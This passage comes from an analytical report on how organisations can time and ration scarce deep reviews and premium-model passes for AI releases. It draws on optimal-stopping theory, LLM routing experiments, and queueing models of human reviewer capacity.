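*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) applies the same recursion to caseworkers who can override a standard rule. In its model, two households arrive each period and one of them can receive a scarce resource, such as housing. The rule gives it to the needier household. The caseworker can give it to the other household instead if that one would benefit more, but has only K overrides for T periods.

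The gain from an override is the difference between the two households' benefits, or zero if the needier household would benefit more. The caseworker should override only when this gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. A deep review is similar because it is also an exception to the normal procedure that uses a scarce resource.

The paper's main theorem concerns how often the caseworker should use an override. If every possible gain became ten times larger, the chance of using an override at each point would stay the same. The value of each future opportunity would also become ten times larger, and so would the threshold, which is the difference between two such values, so the same gains would exceed it. The proof applies this argument one period at a time, starting from the end. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit also has no effect, because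 it cancels out when the caseworker compares the two households.

An organisation with a fixed number of reviews can therefore decide when to use them without putting a money value on harm. It only needs to know relative amounts, for example that one review would avert three times as much harm as another. If all its models became ten times more dangerous, it should review the same releases as before. The scale of harm still matters when it sets the budget, because it should then be willing to pay ten times as much for another review. The theorem also requires the gains from review to follow the same distribution throughout, so it does not cover a programme whose later models are more dangerous than its early ones.

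Once scale cancels out, timing depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its tail (how likely very large gains are). Pokharel and colleagues illustrated this with one override and two periods, using lognormal distributions, whose tail becomes heavier as a parameter called σ increases. The chance of using the override in the first period fell from 32% at σ = 0.5 to 20% at σ = 1.5 and 0.6% at σ = 5. It could never exceed 50%, because an override brings no gain in half of all periods.

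With five overrides and 20 periods, the caseworker saved most overrides for the final periods when the distribution was heavy-tailed, and used them at a nearly constant rate when it was thin-tailed. This is hard to apply in practice because the shape of the tail depends on rare cases, and an organisation that has never seen a disastrous release has little evidence about how often one would occur.

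Pokharel and colleagues then compared the model with records from St Louis, Missouri, for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a formula, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from the placements by fitting a simple decision tree to 34 characteristics of each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction.

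Caseworkers' overrides of the tree's predictions varied with the available places. After a week in which 4.4 more households (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would place a household in a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10% higher, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Caseworkers were also more likely to choose shelters when more households had recently left them.

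The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were 30% lower in November and 41% lower in December than in October, when the US federal fiscal year begins. According to Pokharel and colleagues, the model predicts this kind of early spending when very large gains are rare.

The researchers are cautious about what caused these patterns. They could not observe the gains from overrides, and they point out that the link with available places fits any theory in which scarcity affects discretion. The Monday peak may come from staffing. Households that wait over a weekend may also be in worse condition by Monday, which would change the mix of cases and could raise the override rate even without rationing.

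The calendar evidence is also weak because the paper's model would not usually produce a clear peak at the start of the week or year. In its two-period examples, even most thin-tailed distributions led to more spending in the second period than in the first, and the one exception led to only slightly more in the first. The theorem applies to any programme that meets its assumptions, including a programme of AI releases, but the St Louis records are at most a hint that people ration exceptions this way without being told to.

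### How people ration without a formula

Laboratory experiments give better evidence of how people make these choices, because researchers can compare each decision with the known best policy. In *Human Decision Making in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Beil, Duenyas and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as a product manager with a limited budget. Possible design improvements arrived one after another, and the participants had to accept or reject each one.

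The participants did well when every improvement cost the same, but much worse when the cost rose for the second half of the project. Many gave the future too little weight in the simple version and too much in the harder one, and many concentrated on only the most valuable improvements. As a result, they left too much money unspent in the harder version. They responded to the coming price rise by saving, even though their money would buy less afterward.

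Li, Leider and colleagues used the same kind of task in *Running online experiments using web-conferencing software* (2021) and reported more detailed results. The instructions are in the paper's online supplement. In the simple version, students at the University of Michigan had 5,000 credits and saw ten improvements. Each cost 1,000 credits and returned 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 with equal probability. Before seeing each improvement, students chose the lowest return they would accept. In the harder version, the budget was 6,000 credits, the returns were 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000, and the cost doubled to 2,000 for the last five improvements. Students kept any credits they did not spend.

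In the laboratory sessions, 57% of decisions matched the best policy in the simple version and 56% did in the harder one. Li and colleagues also scored the students' profits on a scale where accepting the first five improvements earns 0 and the best policy earns 1. Scores averaged 0.82 in the simple version but 0.38 in the harder one.

This drop exaggerates how much worse the students did, because the harder version left less to gain over simply accepting the first five improvements. In the simple version, the best policy earns about 25,500 credits on average and accepting the first five improvements earns 20,000. In the harder version, they earn about 28,300 and 26,000. Applying the average scores to these amounts gives the students roughly 96% of the best possible payoff in the simple version and 95% in the harder one (own calculation). They often departed from the best policy, but most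 of those mistakes must have lost them few credits.

A rough threshold also works well in the six-release example. If the organisation reviews any release worth more than 0.5, and uses any leftover reviews on the last releases, it averts 1.438 units on average. This achieves 92% of the improvement that the exact thresholds bring over reviewing the first two releases. The organisation only has to judge whether each release is above or below average.

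The shortcut of setting the threshold at the average value works because there is one review for every three releases. An organisation with two reviews for 50 releases would use both after about four releases and avert 1.5 units on average, compared with the 1.94 it could avert with hindsight (own calculation). That threshold would be far too low for a product that changes every day.

People may also behave differently when they are down to their last review. *Dynamic Decision-making in Operations Management* (Kagan, Leider and Sahin, 2021) compared several kinds of sequential decision. In one task, a student with a fixed number of free meal tokens had to decide when to use them. Most participants looked ahead, but their choices were closer to those from repeatedly solving an easier version of the problem than to the best policy. When participants had to decide when to stop searching, most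 used a fixed rule that ignored the time left. In the earlier search experiments that the paper reviews, people stopped too early more often than too late.

Deciding when to use a single review is a stopping problem of this kind, because using it ends the search. An organisation may therefore be more likely to waste its last review on an early release than to misuse one of several. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were mostly students making decisions for small payments and none of them was reviewing an AI model.

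Beil and colleagues also tested ways to help participants. The best performers in the harder version had split it into two simpler problems, one before the price rise and one after. Suggesting this approach to other participants made little difference, but their results improved significantly when the researchers also gave them a budget plan that explained how and why the best performers had divided the problem. Managers who approve reviews would probably also benefit from a table of thresholds for each stage of the programme, with the reasoning behind it. Pokharel and colleagues similarly suggest that software that advises caseworkers, which usually flags the cases that deserve attention, should also show the value of waiting.

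## Rationing a premium model when future demand is unknown

Calculating the exact thresholds requires a forecast of how valuable future reviews will be. An organisation that has just started using a premium model can't tell how many teams will ask for it, how dangerous next year's releases will be or what the model will cost by then. It can still do better than guessing, but how much better depends on what it knows.

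### Ranking releases without measuring them

Reviewers can often say that one release worries them more than another without putting a number on either. The *secretary problem*, a mathematical puzzle about hiring, covers this case. Suppose an organisation knows how many releases will come but can review only one. The releases arrive in random order, and the organisation can only rank each one against those before it. It wants the best chance of reviewing the most valuable release.

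The best rule is to pass over the first few releases, whatever they are, and then review the first one that ranks above all its predecessors. With six releases, the organisation should pass over two. If the most valuable release comes third, the rule always picks it. If it comes fourth, the rule picks it only when the best of the first three was one of the first two, which happens two times in three. Otherwise, the organisation has already used its review on the third release. The chances for the fifth and sixth positions are 2/4 and 2/5. The most valuable release is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, so the overall chance is

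(1/6) × (1 + 2/3 + 2/4 + 2/5) = 0.428

or about 43%, compared with 17% for choosing at random. In a long series, the organisation should pass over about 37% of the releases, and its chance of picking the best one is also about 37%, whether the series has a hundred releases or a million.

Reviewing the second-best release counts for nothing under this rule, which is odd for an organisation that wants to avert harm. To maximise the average value of the release it reviews, the organisation should start choosing much earlier. With 100 releases and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, passing over the first 37 gives an average of 0.80, while passing over only the first nine gives 0.91 (own calculation).

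The rule relies on releases arriving in random order. If each model is more dangerous than the last, every release ranks above its predecessors, so the rule always uses the review on the third release and never reviews the most dangerous one. AI models have been getting more capable, so a developer of large models should expect this problem. The rule is better suited to routine product updates.

A version of the rule also works when nobody knows how many releases will come, as long as the organisation knows how they are likely to be spread over the year. It waits until the date by which it expects 37% of them to have arrived, then reviews the first release that ranks above all the earlier ones. If releases are equally likely throughout the year, that date is in mid-May. The chance of picking the most valuable release is again at least about 37%, but there is a 37% chance that the organisation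 never uses the review.

### A guarantee from one number

An organisation may be able to estimate the expected highest value among its releases, but not the distribution of each release's value. It can then set a threshold at half that estimate and review the first release that reaches it. On average, this averts at least half as much harm as perfect foresight would. Mathematicians call this result the *prophet inequality* because it compares someone who sees one release at a time with a prophet who sees them all. The releases may differ greatly, but their values must be independent.

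To prove this, let M be the expected highest value, T = M/2 the threshold and q the chance that at least one release reaches T. Whenever the organisation uses its review, it averts at least T, which contributes qT on average, plus the amount by which the reviewed release exceeds T. When any given release arrives, the chance that the review is still available is at least 1 − q, and because the values are independent, this chance does not depend on the new release's value. The extra gain therefore averages at least (1 − q)(M − T) = (1 − q)T. The two parts add up to at least T, half of what the prophet would avert on average.

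No rule is guaranteed to avert more than half as much harm, on average, as a prophet would. Suppose that reviewing the first release would certainly avert 1 unit of harm, and reviewing the second would have a 1% chance of averting 100 units. Every policy that always uses its review averts 1 unit on average, but a prophet would avert 1.99 (own calculation). A programme of harmless updates with a small chance of one disastrous model is rather like this example, so the guarantee is weakest where good timing would help most.

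In easier cases, the rule performs much better than its guarantee. The table compares the methods in the six-release example with one review, assuming the organisation uses a leftover review on the sixth release (own calculation).

| Method | What the organisation must know | Average harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Review the first release | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Pass over two, then take the next best so far | Rankings, the number of releases, and that their order is random | 0.67 |
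| One threshold at half the expected highest value | The expected highest value, and that values are independent | 0.71 |
| Exact thresholds | The full distribution and the number of releases | 0.80 |
| Perfect foresight | Every value in advance | 0.86 |

Compared with reviewing the first release, using rankings alone brings more than half of the improvement that exact thresholds bring. An organisation that can't estimate a distribution can therefore still benefit from timing its reviews, though less than it would with exact thresholds.

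### Adjusting the price as money runs down

These rules suit a single review. A premium model usually involves thousands of smaller purchases, and an organisation can ration those with a shadow price. Finding the right price in advance would again require knowing future demand, so many systems use *pacing*. They start with a rough price, raise it when spending runs ahead of plan and lower it when spending falls behind. A common formula is

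new price = old price × exp(η × (actual spending ÷ planned spending − 1))

where η sets how quickly the price reacts. If η is 0.5, spending 40% more than planned raises the price by 22%, and spending 40% less lowers it by 18% (own calculation).

Pacing needs no forecast of review values, but it assumes that later requests will resemble recent ones and that each request is small compared with the budget. A sudden change breaks the first assumption. Suppose an organisation has $120,000 for the year and plans to spend $10,000 a month. From January to September, it receives plenty of ordinary requests, and reviewing them averts about 1 unit of harm per $1,000. Pacing keeps spending on plan, so by the end of September the organisation has spent $90,000 and averted about 90 units.

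In October, a much more dangerous model arrives. The premium model could usefully do $60,000 worth of work on it, averting 10 units per $1,000. But only $30,000 is left, so the organisation averts at most 300 more units, for a total of 390. If it had known, it would have kept $60,000 for the dangerous model and averted 660 (own calculation). Pacing leads to this mistake because it lowers the price in quiet months to keep up spending, even though low demand in summer is not evidence of low demand in autumn. If a busy start instead pushes the price up and demand then falls, the organisation can end the year with unspent money and a list of rejected requests.

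### Solving the most tasks before the money runs out

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, tested pacing on language models under a strict budget. Tasks arrive one at a time, and a program chooses which model to call. Nobody knows what a call costs until it ends, because the charge depends on the length of the answer. The call that brings total spending to or above the budget still counts if it solves its task, but no later tasks are attempted. One very long answer can therefore use up the remaining budget and leave many later tasks unsolved.

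The program, ADP-HT, works as follows:

1. For each available model, it estimates the chance of solving the task. It adds a margin for uncertainty, so that a model with few trials still gets a chance.
2. It estimates a cautious upper limit on the cost. Instead of predicting an exact length, it sorts possible answers into a few ranges of length and takes the shortest limit that the answer is unlikely to exceed.
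3. It divides this cost by the amount of budget one task may count on, multiplies the result by the shadow price and subtracts it from the chance of success. It calls the model with the highest score.
4. After the call, it raises the shadow price if the charge exceeded the allowance for that call and lowers it otherwise. A slower adjustment uses the average of recent charges to change how much one task may count on.
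5. If the answer was wrong, it tries again only if the best new score clears a bar that rises with each attempt and with overspending on that task. It makes at most four attempts.

The researchers tested routing among five models on mathematics problems from MATH500 and difficult science questions from GPQA. They compared the program with two routers that take the budget into account, a third that paces average spending, and a greedy router that ignores the budget. All the methods had the same warm-up data, which didn't count against the budget.

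Careful rationing helps when the budget is small, but it adds little once there is enough money for almost everything. With a budget of $0.025, ADP-HT solved an average of 216 mathematics problems and 85 science questions, while the best alternative solved 101 and 30. With $0.60 for mathematics and $1.00 for science, ADP-HT's lead over the three budget-aware routers shrank to fewer than five tasks, and the greedy router solved slightly more science questions than it did (269.4 to 268.6).

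Most of the measured benefit came from giving up at the right time. When Qin and colleagues removed the threshold for retries at a budget of $0.05, the program solved 99 fewer mathematics problems and 67 fewer science questions. Freezing the slower spending adjustment reduced the totals by only 5 and 13. They did not freeze the shadow price, so the experiment doesn't show how much that part of pacing contributed. Even at the largest budget, 54% of the money went to the quarter of science questions that stayed unsolved.

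On RouterBench, a public collection of 36,497 queries with recorded answers and costs from 11 models, ADP-HT came first at ten of 14 budgets and fell at most 2.8% short of the leader at the other four. The researchers also compared it with AutoRouter, a commercial service from OpenRouter, on 844 programming problems with 39 models to choose from. With about $0.81, ADP-HT solved 682 problems and AutoRouter's cost-saving setting solved 372.

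At higher budgets, this result reversed. AutoRouter's cost-saving setting solved 732 problems for $1.62, more than ADP-HT solved at any higher budget. Failed connections spoiled several of those ADP-HT runs, but they can hardly explain the run that spent $5.71 and solved 704, because only one of its calls failed. The comparison has only one run per budget, so it is a weak basis for choosing between the two methods at any budget.

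The researchers built an artificial stream of 1,000 tasks for which dynamic programming could compute the best possible policy exactly. ADP-HT solved 92–98% as many tasks as that policy, although it made the same choices only 31–64% of the time. The students who rationed credits in the laboratory also came close to the best result while often making different choices.

### Why the number of remaining tasks matters

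A small example in the same paper shows why a fixed price for each model can fail. One model always costs 4 units of budget and solves 75% of tasks. A second solves every task and costs 1 unit 80% of the time and 9 units otherwise, for an average of 2.6. The second model is more reliable and cheaper on average, but the whole budget is 7.5 units, so a single 9-unit answer exceeds it and ends the service.

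With one or two tasks left, it is better to start with the second model, because ending early would lose few tasks. With three to six left, it is better to start with the first model. For example, with five tasks left, starting with the first model solves 3.70 tasks on average, compared with 3.36 when using only the second. With seven or more left, the second model is the better start, because the predictable first model uses up budget that could pay for several cheap answers.

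The example assumes that an overrun stops everything. An organisation with a flexible budget would lose less. But for one with a hard limit, a review that might run on for months can be a bad choice even if it uses little of the budget on average. The organisation can't judge whether it is a bad choice without knowing roughly how many releases remain.

### Choosing which models to keep available

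An organisation may also have to decide which premium models to make available. Contracts, security checks and usage limits make it hard to keep every model available, and new ones appear every month. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, studied this choice together with the routing of individual queries.

The StageRoute algorithm divides the stream into stages. At the start of each stage, it adds any new models to its candidates. It calculates a high estimate of quality and a low estimate of cost for each candidate, and both move towards the observed averages as evidence accumulates. It then chooses a limited number of models that together have the highest estimated quality within the average budget and each model's capacity, and keeps that set until the next stage. For each query within the stage, it works out what share of the traffic each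 model should get, picks one at random according to those shares, and updates its estimates from the answer's score and cost. New models get tried because their estimates stay favourable until evidence shows otherwise.

The experiment used RouterBench queries. Five models were available at first, and another joined after every 5,000 queries. In the main setting, the system could keep five models at once, change them every 1,000 queries and spend an average of $0.001 per query. Li and Li compared StageRoute with an oracle that knew every model's true quality and cost, a greedy rule that kept the models with the best ratio of quality to cost, and random selection. Their curves, averaged over ten runs, show that StageRoute's cumulative shortfall from the oracle grew much more slowly than that of the greedy rule or random selection. The greedy rule spent too little, and random selection went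 over budget. StageRoute's budget limit is softer than ADP-HT's because StageRoute controls average spending and does not stop when the money runs out.

The paper also proves that, for any method, the total shortfall over T queries can grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3), even if the organisation can keep every model available and switch at any time. This happens when the best model changes periodically and each lead is small, so no method can collect enough evidence to identify the leader before it changes. StageRoute comes close to this limit when there are enough stages and available models.

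The average shortfall per query therefore falls only with the cube root of the number of queries, so halving it takes eight times as many queries (own calculation). This is tolerable for a service that answers millions of questions, but an organisation that releases ten models a year would wait decades for the same improvement if it learned only from its releases. It has to test candidate reviewers on separate trial cases instead. It also has to repeat the trials when new models appear, because the most reliable reviewer last year may no longer be the most reliable.

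### Refusing tasks that the budget cannot finish

In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a budget among queries to a single model. They knew all the queries in advance, so their experiment did not test saving some of the budget for future requests. It does show what happens when a task, like many deep reviews, needs a minimum amount of work before it brings any benefit.

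When the researchers let a model reason for longer about mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed near zero at first, then rose quickly and finally levelled off or fell. Their method, CLEAR, uses this shape:

1. A small language model predicts how many tokens each problem needs before the main model is likely to solve it.
2. CLEAR assumes that the benefit is zero up to that point, then rises quickly, peaks and declines.
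3. It tries out a shadow price for tokens and calculates the best allowance for each problem at that price. A problem gets nothing if its benefit would be smaller than its cost.
4. It adds up the allowances. If the total exceeds the budget, it raises the price, and if money is left over, it lowers the price. It repeats this until the total matches the budget.

The main tests ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixed streams of 500 mathematics problems. With an average of 256 tokens per problem, CLEAR answered 14.6% of a balanced stream correctly, compared with 3.0% when every problem got the same allowance. On a mostly easy stream, the figures were 33.0% and 9.0%. With 2,048 tokens per problem, CLEAR's advantage fell to 1.2 percentage points on the balanced stream and disappeared on the mostly easy one. CLEAR also improved results on three programming benchmarks by 3.6 to 6.5 points.

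When the budget was tight, giving more tokens to problems that looked longer did worse than splitting the tokens equally. The weighted split solved only 0.6% of the problems in the balanced stream, because the long problems took most of the tokens and still did not get enough. An organisation that allocates reviewer time in proportion to how difficult each release looks could make the same mistake.

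A much simpler rule did nearly as well as CLEAR. It kept the problems with the shortest predicted solutions, as many as the budget could cover, and refused the rest. It solved 14.2% of the problems in the balanced stream and 32.8% in the easy one. In a few other settings, a simple cut-off beat CLEAR. Wan and colleagues' results therefore strongly support refusing tasks that the budget can't finish, but give weaker evidence that the exact price matters.

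Each abandoned mathematics problem loses one mark, but a release whose review is abandoned may be the most dangerous one in the programme. Whatever makes it dangerous may also make it hard to review. An organisation that lacks the resources to finish a review still has to decide whether the release should go ahead.

### From thousands of queries to a few releases

All three experiments involve hundreds or thousands of small decisions, and the programs usually get immediate feedback on whether an answer was right. A series of releases may involve only six large decisions, and it can take years to learn whether skipping a review mattered. The two- to fivefold gains in the experiments therefore don't predict how much an organisation would gain by timing its deep reviews better.

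Chance also matters much more in a short series. If review values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of their total is about 24% of its average for six releases and 0.6% for 10,000 queries (own calculation). Overspending by 20% over 10,000 queries is therefore a good reason to raise a router's price, but an organisation that overspends by 20% after three releases may just have had two worrying releases in a row. The organisation should base its price on what it knows about coming releases and adjust it only slightly in response to spending.

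Some findings follow from having a limited budget and tasks that vary in cost, so they don't require a program that learns from thousands of results. An organisation with six releases can still refuse work it can't finish, set a limit before extending a review that has found nothing, and plan with a cautious cost estimate instead of the average. It can also expect careful rationing to matter most when the budget covers only a small part of the demand.

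The routing methods could be useful inside a deep review. In an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face incident, a cheap model could read every record of the agents' behaviour and send selected records to a premium model. This would involve thousands of small routing decisions, as in the experiments.

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, each answer could be checked against a known solution or a set of tests. They leave open-ended work such as code review for future research, because a program would have to rely on an uncertain judge. Their objective also counts every solved task equally, but a review may depend on a single record out of thousands. A review team would need to weight records by the harm they might reveal. It would also need to allow for cases where the premium model overturns a correct judgement.

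### If the same money buys more next year

Saving money for a premium model may also help because the price may fall. If a fixed level of performance becomes five times cheaper in a year, the money for one pass today (one complete run of the model over a release) will buy five passes next year. The organisation should spend the money now only if one pass now averts more harm than five extra passes would avert next year.

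A pass today can be worth buying even if it is less than five times as valuable as the average pass next year. Suppose that this year's release and next year's each have 12 units of avertable harm, and that every pass averts half of what remains. One pass now averts 6 units. If the organisation has no other money for next year's release, the five passes it could buy by waiting would avert 11.6 units, so it should wait. If it already plans two passes for next year's release, five more would avert only 2.9 units, so it should use the money now (own calculation). Falling prices are a reason to save only as long as later releases would otherwise have too few passes.

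The effect is also smaller over shorter waits. At the same rate of decline, a given sum buys about 14% more after one month and 50% more after three (own calculation). A developer that launches a model every month should therefore raise its threshold only a little when comparing this release with the next. Any chance that the programme will end or the department will lose its unspent money makes later passes worth proportionately less.

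Prices don't always fall for the models an organisation wants. The RouterBench data that Li and Li used show prices both falling and rising, although the models are now several generations old. Li and Li list the 11 models in order of release, with an average score and cost per query. Claude-v1, an early model, scored 0.648 at a cost of $0.0059. Mixtral 8x7B, the last on the list, scored 0.650 for $0.0004, so about the same performance had become 14 times cheaper. But the highest-scoring model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.805 and cost $0.0079, 35% more than Claude-v1 (own calculation). An organisation that had saved money for the best available model would have got a better model but fewer passes for the same money.

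A review can cost more even when the price per token falls. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. If a new model with that discount used 50% more tokens to review the same release, the review would cost 20% more (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). An organisation should therefore record the cost of complete reviews and use it for planning.

Whether to wait for lower prices depends on what the organisation means by high reliability. It may mean a fixed standard, such as finding 90% of the flaws that testers deliberately planted in a product. Cheaper models will probably reach that standard later, so money saved now will buy more then, and the threshold for spending it now should be higher. A fixed standard suits products that change little between versions.

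A premium model may also mean the best model available. A developer has reason to want the best reviewer for its newest model, because one that reliably caught flaws in last year's model may miss subtler flaws in a more capable one. The standard then rises with every release, and the cost of meeting it may rise too. The developer can still save money in case a more dangerous release is coming, but that money may not buy more reviews then than it would now.

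## Human reviewers, queues and reserve capacity

An organisation can't save reviewers' unused time for later, which is a reason to keep reviewers busy every week. But several urgent requests may arrive at once, so it also has a reason to keep some of them free.

### When output outruns reviewers

Reviewers can examine everything properly only if

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewer time available

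Two reviewers who each work 46 weeks a year provide 92 reviewer-weeks. Twelve releases that need six reviewer-weeks each take 72 of them. Sixteen releases would take 96, so the reviewers would have to skip some releases or hurry (own calculation).

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, worked out how long an institution can stay within this limit when its load keeps growing. If the load grows by a fraction g each year and capacity stays the same, the limit is reached after

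ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

In the example, capacity is 1.28 times the load. If the load grew 30% a year, it would exceed capacity after about eleven months, and at 15% a year after 21 months (own calculation). Doubling the number of reviewers would delay the overload by only 2.6 years at 30% growth. Naito concludes that hiring postpones the overload and that only slower growth in the load can prevent it.

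However, hiring can postpone it for a long time. If the organisation in the example added one reviewer a year, it would stay within the limit for more than six years at 30% growth, but for less than five months if the load tripled every year (own calculation). Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. A developer decides how many models it releases, so it can slow down when its reviewers fall behind. An outside evaluator can turn clients away, but those clients can still release their models.

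The number of changes to review can grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, which in June 2025 set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. The study tracked 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they take effect, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

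The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled, so reviewers were not doing twice as much careful work. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up the difference in coverage, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

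Evidence from open-source software points mostly the same way. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as leading AI projects produced more code. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although they were merged faster. Comment counts are a rough measure of scrutiny, since bots wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

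### What hurried reviewers miss

An organisation may not notice that its reviews are getting worse, because it sees only the flaws that reviewers find. Suppose 12 releases a year each have a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and reviewers find 60% of the flaws. On average, they find 1.4 flaws a year and miss 1.0. If the number of releases doubles and hurried reviewers find only 40% of the flaws, they find 1.9 and miss 2.9 (own calculation). The annual report then lists a third more flaws, which looks like progress, even though three times as many reach the public.

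The best-known evidence that hurried review is worse comes from a study of US patent examiners by the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. Examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. According to Naito's summary of the evidence, they then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Promoted examiners have more experience, which should improve their decisions, so the loss of time is a plausible cause. However, examining patents differs from testing AI models, and the size of the effect may not be the same.

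The software company's results are more reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly as human review decreased. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

They also explain why this is only weak evidence that nothing was lost. The number of undone changes per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, and the share stayed flat only because total pull requests rose faster. Neither measure counts outages or code that will be hard to maintain. The more important limit for deep review is that these measures mostly reflect common mistakes that someone notices soon. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 changes and causes a disaster would hardly affect them.

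Reviewers who can't read everything carefully can read a sample carefully and leave the rest to automatic checks. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of this for AI companies. Independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, perhaps for 90 minutes. The staff must explain, without help from AI, what the work does and why they built it that way. Until they can, the company may not release anything that depends on the work. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

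These audits would show whether the staff understand their own work, but they may understand it even when it has a dangerous flaw. The auditors also need months of access and as much initial training as a new engineer, so the 90 minutes are a small part of the time required. The proposal has not been tested yet.

### Why busy reviewers mean long waits

Reviewers can have enough time over a whole year and still fall behind in a busy month. The simplest model of a queue gives the average wait before a review starts:

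average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 80%, a release waits four times as long as a review takes, and at 95% it waits 19 times as long. If a review takes two weeks, those waits are eight weeks and 38 weeks.

The formula follows from two facts. A new release waits for all the releases ahead of it, so the average wait, W, equals the average number ahead, N, times the average review time, T. In the long run, N also equals the arrival rate times the average time a release spends waiting and in review, W + T. The arrival rate times T is ρ, so substituting for N in the first equation gives W = ρ × (W + T), and solving for W gives the formula.

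This derivation assumes one reviewer, who takes releases in the order they arrive. It also assumes that releases arrive at random times and stay in the queue until they are reviewed, and that review times vary so widely that the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. If every review took the same amount of time, the wait would be half as long. If releases also arrived at equal intervals, they would wait only if the reviewer had more work than time. Clustered launches, like those in November 2026, make the wait longer for outside evaluators.

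The result is also a long-run average. When reviewers are busy 95% of the time, a queue needs hundreds of reviews to grow to its average length, so a programme with six releases a year would never reach that length. The lesson for a small programme is that waits grow slowly as reviewers start to get busier, then very fast as their last free time disappears.

Sharing work among reviewers helps a great deal. The table compares one reviewer with five who can all do the same work and take releases from a single queue (own calculation).

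| Share of time busy | Average wait with one reviewer, in review times | Average wait with five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.5 |

Five specialists who can't do one another's reviews have five separate queues, each with the longer waits shown in the middle column. Training a biologist to do some of the cybersecurity reviews can therefore shorten waits, even if she is slower at them than the cybersecurity specialist.

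### Deciding what joins the queue

Each review delays the ones queued behind it, and that delay counts against starting it. If a review takes two weeks and five other releases are waiting behind it, starting it adds ten weeks of delay in total. If each week of delay does 0.3 units of harm, the review is worth starting only if it averts more than 3 units (own calculation). If the queue were empty, only the reviewer's time would count against the review.

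*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule for social networks based on this idea. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer (own calculation). A program decides whether to keep each post and whether to also send it to a person. It sends the post only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to the program is greater than the delay the review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, the rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

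Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, added the possibility that the AI gets worse. An AI system handles a stream of cases and gives each a risk score. The organisation sends a case to a person if

expected loss from leaving it to the AI ≥ cost of the review + cost of making the queue one case longer

The last term is the shadow price of reviewer time. It rises with the backlog, so the organisation should send fewer cases to reviewers when they are busy. When the AI becomes less reliable, both sides rise. The rise on the left is a reason to send more cases, but the right side rises because more cases will need reviewers in the coming weeks, which is a reason to send fewer now. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls, but only by assuming that the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion.

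Reviewers can become overloaded at this point. Suppose 100 cases arrive each week and reviewers can handle 40. When the AI works well, 20 cases need a person. When it works badly, 60 do. Over eight bad weeks, the backlog grows by 20 cases a week to 160, and reviewers need eight good weeks to clear it. If the AI works badly more than half the time, they never catch up (own calculation). Wang and Rachev prove more generally that if the cases people must handle exceed the reviewers' capacity on average, no rule for choosing cases can keep both the queue and the risk within limits. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

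A release programme could have the same problem when a new generation of models arrives. If the cheap tests work less well on the new models, every release will need more attention at the same time from the same experts who would have to repair the tests.

The figures from the paper's simulation are less useful than its proofs. The paper lists a capacity of 7.5 cases a minute for five reviewers who each handle 1.2, when the correct total is 6. It reports that taking the backlog into account cut the total cost from 58.4 with a fixed threshold to 27.0. Responding to changes in the AI's reliability as well lowered the cost only to 26.1, but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. In the model, reviewers make no mistakes however long the queue is, which the patent evidence contradicts. Real reviewers would miss more under pressure, so a bad spell would do more harm than the model predicts.

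### Putting an AI judge in front of the reviewers

An organisation can also use an AI model to reject poor work before it reaches a person. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, studied when this helps. In their model, AI workers produce outputs, an AI judge screens some or all of them, and a person checks every output that the judge passes or does not screen. The AI workers redo any output that the judge or the person rejects.

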